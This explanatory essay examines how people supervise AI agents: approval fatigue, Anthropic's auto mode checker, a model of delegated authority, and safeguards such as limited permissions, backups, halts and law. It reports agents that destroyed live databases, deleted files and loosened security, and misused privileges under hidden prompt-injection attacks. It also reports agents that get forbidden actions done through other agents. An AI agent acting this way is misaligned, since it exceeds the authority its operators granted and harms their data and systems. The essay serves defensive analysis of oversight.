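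Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff were also gaining experience, so the agent's improvement may not explain all of the fall.

Among customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that made these estimates sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average, and people are least likely to be checking long, complex jobs.

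### What is an approval worth?

Press reports often say Anthropic found that users approve 93% or 97% of an agent's requests. The 93% figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes it to "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it calculated the figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

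A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those five and 25 that are merely unhelpful has the same 97% approval rate as a careless user who refuses 30 at random and probably lets all five dangerous ones through. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which is more informative. They are evidently willing to refuse when they think about what they are approving, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

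Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks with the agent, and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

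Auto mode, in which a second model checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers and the model together did hardly better than the model alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the model let through (5%), compared with 13.6% overall.

The testers had no stake in the code, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. But users' settings support its view that many people don't want to review each command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that never asks for permission. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and almost all of those users have a rule broad enough to allow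 nearly anything.

How much safety is lost when people stop reviewing an agent's commands depends on how many dangerous ones they were catching. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, removing them lets about 16% more through, which a modest improvement in the agent would offset. But removing a careful engineer who catches 90% would let through ten times as many, so the agent would have to become ten times more reliable to keep the risk the same.

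### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, not necessarily less. A beginner who reviews every action before it runs seldom needs to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse the action instead. Someone who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt, so experienced users should interrupt more often. This could well be better supervision, because a person who no longer answers 50 requests an hour can watch where the work is going and step in when it matters.

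Supervision could also be worse than the interruptions suggest. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A correction may prevent serious damage, but most of these interruptions look like ordinary collaboration.

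Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead if experienced users assign longer turns. Suppose a beginner's turns contain 10 actions each and an expert's contain 30. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns and the expert 9%, the expert interrupts less often per action, about once in 333 compared with once in 200 for the beginner.

Whether people can intervene in time matters more than either rate. If an agent designs a program badly, someone can still interrupt it, or test the code and reject it before anyone uses it. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, too quickly for an interruption to save it. Switching from approval to monitoring is therefore reasonable for work that people can undo, but reckless for live databases or large payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

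The best test would compare the share of harmful actions that new and experienced users stop before the actions take effect, but nobody has published this. The nearest evidence comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode also has its own checker, so the result doesn't support running an agent without checks.

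### Why people stop watching

The problem predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that engineers automate a factory because they consider the operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add an alarm, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. In 2003, the alarm in FirstEnergy's control room failed and nobody there noticed.

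An operator who only watches also gets out of practice. Operators usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in ordinary operation, and time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant.

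Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency among experts as well as beginners. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do when a programmer starts an agent and turns to something else. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people without the aid missed 3%.

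The same post describes a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Better code would explain some of this, but the change fits the pattern of the older experiments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, tools and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, supervisors also do less of the work themselves and lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

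Mitchell and colleagues add that this could make the agents worse, though they haven't shown that it has. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve anything that sounds confident, and the developer counts each approval as a success, the next model learns to write confident summaries that discourage questions.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other settings, such as people writing essays with a chatbot, and doesn't establish that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so it might be fatigue that a break would cure. The distinction matters because a company can schedule breaks far more easily than it can replace engineers who have forgotten how its systems work.

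Some of the paper's remedies address fatigue and others address lost skill. Supervisors could take turns, write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the job without the agent. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give supervisors who miss them a rest. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid this loss of trust if the employer reveals each one afterwards, as airports can do when they test baggage screeners.

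Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act. The distinction is fair, but users have already adapted in one way, by turning off the permission requests.

### How a safer agent can cause a larger loss

People may also respond to a better agent by giving it more to do. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why this can matter more than their lapses of attention. Let A be the amount of authority a principal gives an agent. Each unit might be one more employer whose payroll the agent may change, and each brings in a benefit b. The agent fails with probability p. A failure costs kA², so twice the authority means four times the loss, perhaps because fewer working systems are left to fall back on. The principal's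 expected net benefit is

bA − pkA²

An extra unit of authority is worth adding until its expected cost, 2pkA, equals its benefit b. The best choice for the principal is therefore

A = b / (2pk)

Suppose b and k are both $1 million. If p is 0.1, the principal chooses 5 units of authority and a failure costs $25 million. If the developer makes the agent ten times more reliable, so that p is 0.01, the principal chooses 50 units and a failure costs $2.5 billion, a catastrophe that the less reliable agent could not cause. The expected loss rises from $2.5 million to $25 million. The principal's choice is still sensible, because the expected net benefit also rises tenfold, from $2.5 million to $25 million.

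In this model, the possible loss passes $1 billion once p falls below about 1.6%. Further improvements make a catastrophe less likely but larger, and the expected loss keeps growing. This pattern doesn't depend on the exact formula. For example, if the loss grew with the cube of A, the same improvement would raise authority and expected loss about threefold and the possible loss about 32-fold.

The result is much worse if other people bear most of the loss. If the principal pays only a share s of it, the best choice for the principal becomes b/(2spk), and the expected loss to everyone is

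pkA² = bA / (2s)

The benefit is bA, so society is worse off on average whenever the principal bears less than half of the loss. If the principal bears a tenth of it, the expected loss is five times the benefit.

| Chance of failure | Who pays, and any ceiling | Authority | Possible loss | Expected loss | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Principal pays all | 5 | $25 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
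| 0.01 | Principal pays all | 50 | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $25 million |
| 0.1 | Principal pays 10% | 50 | $2.5 billion | $250 million | −$200 million |
| 0.01 | Principal pays 10% | 500 | $250 billion | $2.5 billion | −$2 billion |
| 0.01 | Principal pays all, ceiling of 5 | 5 | $25 million | $250,000 | $4.75 million |
| 0.01 | Principal pays all, ceiling of 30 | 30 | $900 million | $9 million | $21 million |

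When the principal pays a tenth of the cost of a failure, making the agent safer makes society worse off, because the principal gives the agent so much more authority. Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company that owns $50 million can't lose more than that, so beyond about 7 units of authority, giving the agent more doesn't increase the company's loss from a failure. In this model, the company would keep adding authority without limit.

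A principal that trusts an agent too much does the same damage as one that shifts the loss to others. If the true chance of failure is 0.1 but the principal believes it is 0.01, it chooses 50 units and the expected loss is $250 million, the same as if it bore only a tenth of the loss.

A fixed limit on authority removes the problem. With a limit of 5 units, a tenfold improvement in reliability cuts the expected loss tenfold and leaves the possible loss at $25 million. That limit lowers the principal's expected earnings from $25 million to $4.75 million, so there would be strong pressure to raise it. A limit of 30 units keeps the possible loss below $1 billion and reduces the expected earnings by only $4 million, because the last units of authority add little to the expected earnings but a great deal to the possible loss.

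Real principals may not expand an agent's authority as quickly as the model predicts. If p falls tenfold, the expected loss rises only if authority grows by more than a factor of √10 (about 3.2). The lag Anthropic found between what agents can do and what people let them do is therefore protective while it lasts. In Anthropic's data, use of automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience, and the longest turns nearly doubled in length in three months. Nobody measured how much the chance of a serious failure changed over the same period, so these figures can't show whether the expected loss rose or fell.

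### Can safety work make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general version of this argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her get higher first, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

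Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- a safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be;
- safety work makes AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails;
- people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false. They don't apply it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Their argument also differs from the authority model, in which failure is never certain and the danger grows because the principal chooses to expand the agent's authority.

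Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices. Each further step toward perfect safety is also harder, while causing damage requires no precision. If AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make failure impossible, but they don't show that failure is certain within any particular time. Delaying it by several centuries would greatly benefit the people living then.

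Another reply is to consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town is now first, but it still saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this example but answer that nobody can be so sure of an AI disaster, and that if small failures no longer alarm people, investment may speed up and bring a final disaster sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated.

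People might also learn from a serious first failure, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a terrible one. On learning, Cappelen and colleagues reply with their climbing analogy that if chalk is harmful on one climb, it is harmful on the next, and they add that institutions may learn too slowly. They consider the benefits too speculative to rely on. Their reply about learning is weak for smaller accidents. CrowdStrike, for example, learned from a single outage and began releasing its small files in stages.

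The remaining reply is to reduce the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind but argue that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that nobody can undo a death. They make an exception for measures that both help prevent a climber's fall and soften it, such as handles fixed to the rock. Handles may let her climb higher, but she can also grab one as she falls, so they could be a great idea.

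A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* objects that the argument overlooks pausing, which the reader considers the main safety measure people are proposing. This objection seems right, because the third premise holds only if AI keeps getting more powerful while safety work postpones the failure. If developers stop at a certain level of power, or principals cap an agent's authority, a later failure need not be worse.

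Auto mode is a real example of something like the chalk. Anthropic promotes it both for blocking dangerous commands and for letting Claude work unattended for longer, and reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. In the flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was about 2.6 times less common with auto mode. If those rates applied to all work, people would have to delegate 2.6 times as much before the total number of harmful actions returned to its old level, which is far more than a 25% increase. The largest possible loss could still grow if people let the agent change live systems they used to manage themselves.

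## Which limits keep one agent's failure small?

The most dependable limits still work if the agent makes a mistake and nobody is watching. If the payroll agent's account can't reach the backups, for example, no command from the agent can destroy them. Other safeguards work only if somebody notices an error and acts in time, which people failed to do at Knight Capital, FirstEnergy and OpenAI.

| Safeguard | Step of the accident it interrupts | Main cost |
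|---|---|---|
| Permissions limited to the task | The error reaches a critical system | Legitimate commands refused |
| Separate test and live systems | The error reaches a critical system | A second system to run |
| Staged release | The error spreads | Slower updates |
| Approval by two people | Nobody stops it in time | Staff time |
| Automatic halts | Nobody stops it in time | Stoppages after false alarms |
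| Delay before irreversible actions | Nobody stops it in time | Urgent work has to wait |
| Independent backups | Nobody can undo the effects | Storage and practice |

### Limited permissions and separate systems

The agent's account, or a separate program that runs the agent's commands, has to enforce the limits on the agent's permissions, because a model can ignore its instructions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with attacks hidden in their tasks. The models misused their permissions in 91% of cases on average, or 79% when the agent made a plan first. The more capable models tended to do worse, because they were better at following complex instructions, including an attacker's.

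Agents can cause serious damage even when no one is attacking them. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), agents given ordinary requests deleted original files, cleared whole folders and loosened security settings across a machine. The researchers searched for wordings that caused such failures, so their results don't show how often this happens in normal use.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks an agent's commands outside the model. The agent submits a structured request, a separate program accepts or refuses it, a third component runs the command, and a fourth keeps the record. Attacks succeeded in 98.3% of cases without this system and 7.7% with it, but the system refused 11.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, an agent that needed 500 commands would have about 55 refused, and an engineer in a hurry might well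 bypass the system by giving the agent an administrator account.

Separating test and live systems protects the live data while an agent experiments. Replit began doing this automatically for customers' databases after its agent destroyed Lemkin's data. The separation fails if one credential works in both systems, as PocketOS's token did.

### Backups and delays

Even a backup that the agent can't reach is useful only if someone knows how to restore it, and it gives little protection against damage that people notice late. If the payroll agent miscalculates everyone's tax and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every backup will contain the mistake by the time anyone notices at the end of the year.

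Some actions can be undone only if someone has prepared for it in advance. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that save whatever they are about to change so they can restore it later. Such a tool would copy a database before deleting it. Payments and emails to people outside the company can't be undone once they go through, so the system holds them back until agents earlier in the queue have finished.

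In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to reverse changes to files and databases and found that success depended on what the system had saved and what had changed since. For example, if a colleague has edited a file since the agent overwrote it, restoring the old version may erase those edits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found any form of undo in only 27 of 435 works.

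A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion does. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that someone notices the missing data. The chance that someone notices within 48 hours is

1 − 0.95^48 ≈ 0.91

compared with practically none in nine seconds. But a delay is useless in an emergency, since nobody can wait two days to disconnect an overloaded power line.

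### Approval by two people

A second approver helps only if both people check carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two such testers working independently would stop about 25%, far fewer than one careful engineer who catches 90%. Two careful engineers could stop 99%, although each may relax because the other is checking. Companies should therefore reserve these approvals for rare, serious actions.

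Many tools don't require approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studied tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run any command. An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own, and some of the rest let the model supply the confirmation. The program running the agent may still ask its user to confirm, but many users turn these requests off.

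An approver may also be unable to tell what a command does from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents 102 pairs of tasks. The request is the same in both tasks, such as running a script to deploy a project, but in one of them the script also damages an unrelated file. An approver who reads only the command can't tell the two apart. Jing's system ties each approval to the exact command that will run, which stops an agent from changing the command after approval but doesn't help an approver who has misunderstood it.

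### Staged release and automatic halts

If the server agent's vendor first tries new instructions on ten of its 3,000 customers, an error that appears immediately will harm ten companies instead of all of them. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 would probably escape this test, but it would harm only about three companies. The dangerous faults are those that appear only after the test ends and then affect every customer. A longer test would catch more of them, but it would also delay security fixes that customers may need urgently.

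When an error spreads too fast for people to intervene, an automatic halt can stop it. Stock markets have decades of experience with this.

In 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which makes brokers responsible for the orders they and their customers send to exchanges. A broker's systems must check each order before it goes out and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that looks mistaken because of its price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

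The rule works only if brokers set up the limits properly. It was already in force in 2012, when Knight's account limit couldn't block any orders. Merrill Lynch had working limits but set some of them far too high. The SEC fined the firm $12.5 million in 2016, saying Merrill had allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that traded about 79,000 a day.

A trading error at Citigroup in London shows the difference between blocking an order and warning about it. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Fixed limits blocked $255 billion of it. The software let the trader dismiss the warnings about the rest without reading them all, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

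Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. Separate rules pause trading in individual shares whose prices change unusually fast.

The best evidence for halts comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The fall in a major futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In March 2020 the 7% halt stopped the whole market on four days, and prices never reached the 13% threshold, though nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the halts.

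Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds while the shares inside them weren't trading. China introduced market-wide halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends halts for platforms that many companies' agents share, and keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

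The equivalent of the market access rule for a single agent is a fixed limit on how much it can do in a given time. If the payroll agent's account can erase at most four servers an hour, erasing all 400 would take 100 hours, and somebody would almost certainly notice. But a limit restricts only the actions it covers, so this one wouldn't stop the agent from changing everyone's tax code.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

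*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) combines many of these limits in a framework for deciding what to delegate, to whom and with how much freedom. The framework covers people who delegate to agents and agents that delegate to other agents. The paper is a proposal from Google DeepMind and reports no experiments.

How much freedom an agent gets depends largely on whether its work can be undone. Agents can have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, they get access only while they do a task, sometimes after a person approves it. The system can automatically pass a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but it must stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

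The framework also requires that the result can be checked. If a task is too hard to verify, the system keeps splitting it until a test or a qualified person can check each piece. This suits programming, where automated tests are common. But the whole can be wrong even if every piece passes its test. The multi-agent framework lists this as a common weakness and recommends checking the final result against the original request.

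Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise properly. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents but give no number, because the right number depends on the task and on how many errors are acceptable. If each agent needs one five-minute decision an hour, a person could handle at most 12 agents, with no time for anything else. They also warn that frequent requests lead to careless approval, and that companies may keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

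Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a company's agent A gives work to B, which gives part of it to C. Under the proposal, B must check C's work, answer to A for it, and pass on only the permissions C needs. At certain points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

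An agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance of liability is meaningful only if a company or an insurer will cover the losses. The paper suggests deposits that the agent's side would lose after a failure. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) similarly argues that employers can question or discipline a colleague who approves a change, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone.

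Researchers have tested parts of this approach separately, including Jing's permission checks and Waghmare and Sufi's classes of reversibility. The larger system, a market in which agents bid for work and build reputations, appears to be untested.

### When several agents fail like one

Dividing work among ten agents gives little protection if they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with forecasting questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is

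N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents on one model are worth about 1.4 independent ones. With different models the correlation was about 0.40, so ten agents were worth about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.40, even a thousand agents are worth only 2.5.

Other studies find that models from different developers share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models. According to the multi-agent framework, it found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time.

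Forecasts and quizzes are very different from server maintenance, and a second model can still be a useful checker, as Anthropic's auto mode was. But two such checkers built on the same model would probably miss many of the same commands, so a company shouldn't multiply their error rates as if their errors were independent.

Shared credentials also remove the separation between agents. If ten agents use one administrator account, each has the permissions of all ten, and the log may not show which of them acted. Agents with separate accounts can still get around their limits. For example, one that isn't allowed to delete a server can ask one that is, and language models tend to treat such requests as legitimate. The framework recommends checking authority again before every sensitive action. It also warns that shutting down a coordinating agent may leave its helpers running, so the shutdown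 has to include them.

A supervisor shared by several agents can be overwhelmed when they go wrong together. The framework suggests setting a maximum review load for each person and slowing or pausing the agents if that person's workload exceeds it. These controls are easiest to apply within one company. Once an agent has sent money or data to another organisation, the agent's owner needs help from that organisation or a court to reverse the action. The framework is a guide for analysing risks and, like Google DeepMind's paper, doesn't test its recommendations.

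### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

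Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

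Even then, the Act won't cover every dangerous agent. An agent that controlled a power grid or set the doses in hospital drug pumps would probably be high-risk. The payroll company's maintenance agent probably wouldn't be, because the employment category concerns decisions about workers, not server repairs. Article 14 also doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to stop a system. A stop button would satisfy part of the duty, but it couldn't have prevented a deletion that took nine seconds.

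Some industries have stricter rules that apply with or without AI. Since January 2025, EU banks and insurers that restore backups on their own systems have had to use equipment separate from the system that failed. The market access rule applies to American brokers whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent creates the order. But the United States has no general federal law that requires companies to supervise their agents, and the California and New York laws mainly apply to developers.

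### Contract and liability

Outside these rules, contracts and ordinary liability law decide who pays. A company generally can't escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a customer after its chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

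Large losses are harder to recover because software suppliers usually limit their liability by contract, often to roughly what the customer has paid. After the 2024 outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such a cap may not limit.

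People without a contract may be in a weaker position, because in many countries someone who has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage generally can't sue a stranger for carelessness. For software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules let private individuals claim for destroyed data, but not for data used professionally. A business like PocketOS would still have to rely on its contracts.

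The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives companies only a limited reason to restrict their agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could also win work by skipping expensive checks, and they want mandatory minimum checks for tasks such as making payments and handling health data.

### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

Limits can make an agent much less useful. *APPA* (2026) tested a system that restricts where an agent can send information. In one set of tests, agents using the system completed 69–77% of their tasks, and no attacks succeeded. In comparable tests without enforcement, agents completed 90–92.5% of their tasks, but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded. How many tasks agents complete under limits also depends on the system's design. Agents using a rival system that enforced limits completed only 36–45% of tasks, while APPA helps an agent find a permitted way to continue after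 a refusal.

A few irreversible actions seem to account for most of the danger, so strict limits can leave ordinary work alone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects were, then applied approval rules to recordings of agents at work. The rules would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could trace one to an attack. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data caught 18. Their method added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. At five minutes each, those requests would take 45 minutes to review.

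This result is promising but preliminary. By the rule of three, the true miss rate for harmful actions could still be about 10%, even with 29 successes out of 29. The classes are also uncertain, because an AI-assisted reviewer's final ratings matched the researchers' list for only 75 of 148 tools.

The reply is also weaker for reversible actions that affect many systems at once, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update. Copying private data is another difficult case, because it is irreversible but leaves the original system unchanged.

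A company should therefore require approval for actions that are hard to undo, reveal private data or affect many systems at once. The payroll agent would have to ask before erasing a server or changing all 400 servers at once. It could still update one server at a time and restart crashed programs all night without asking.
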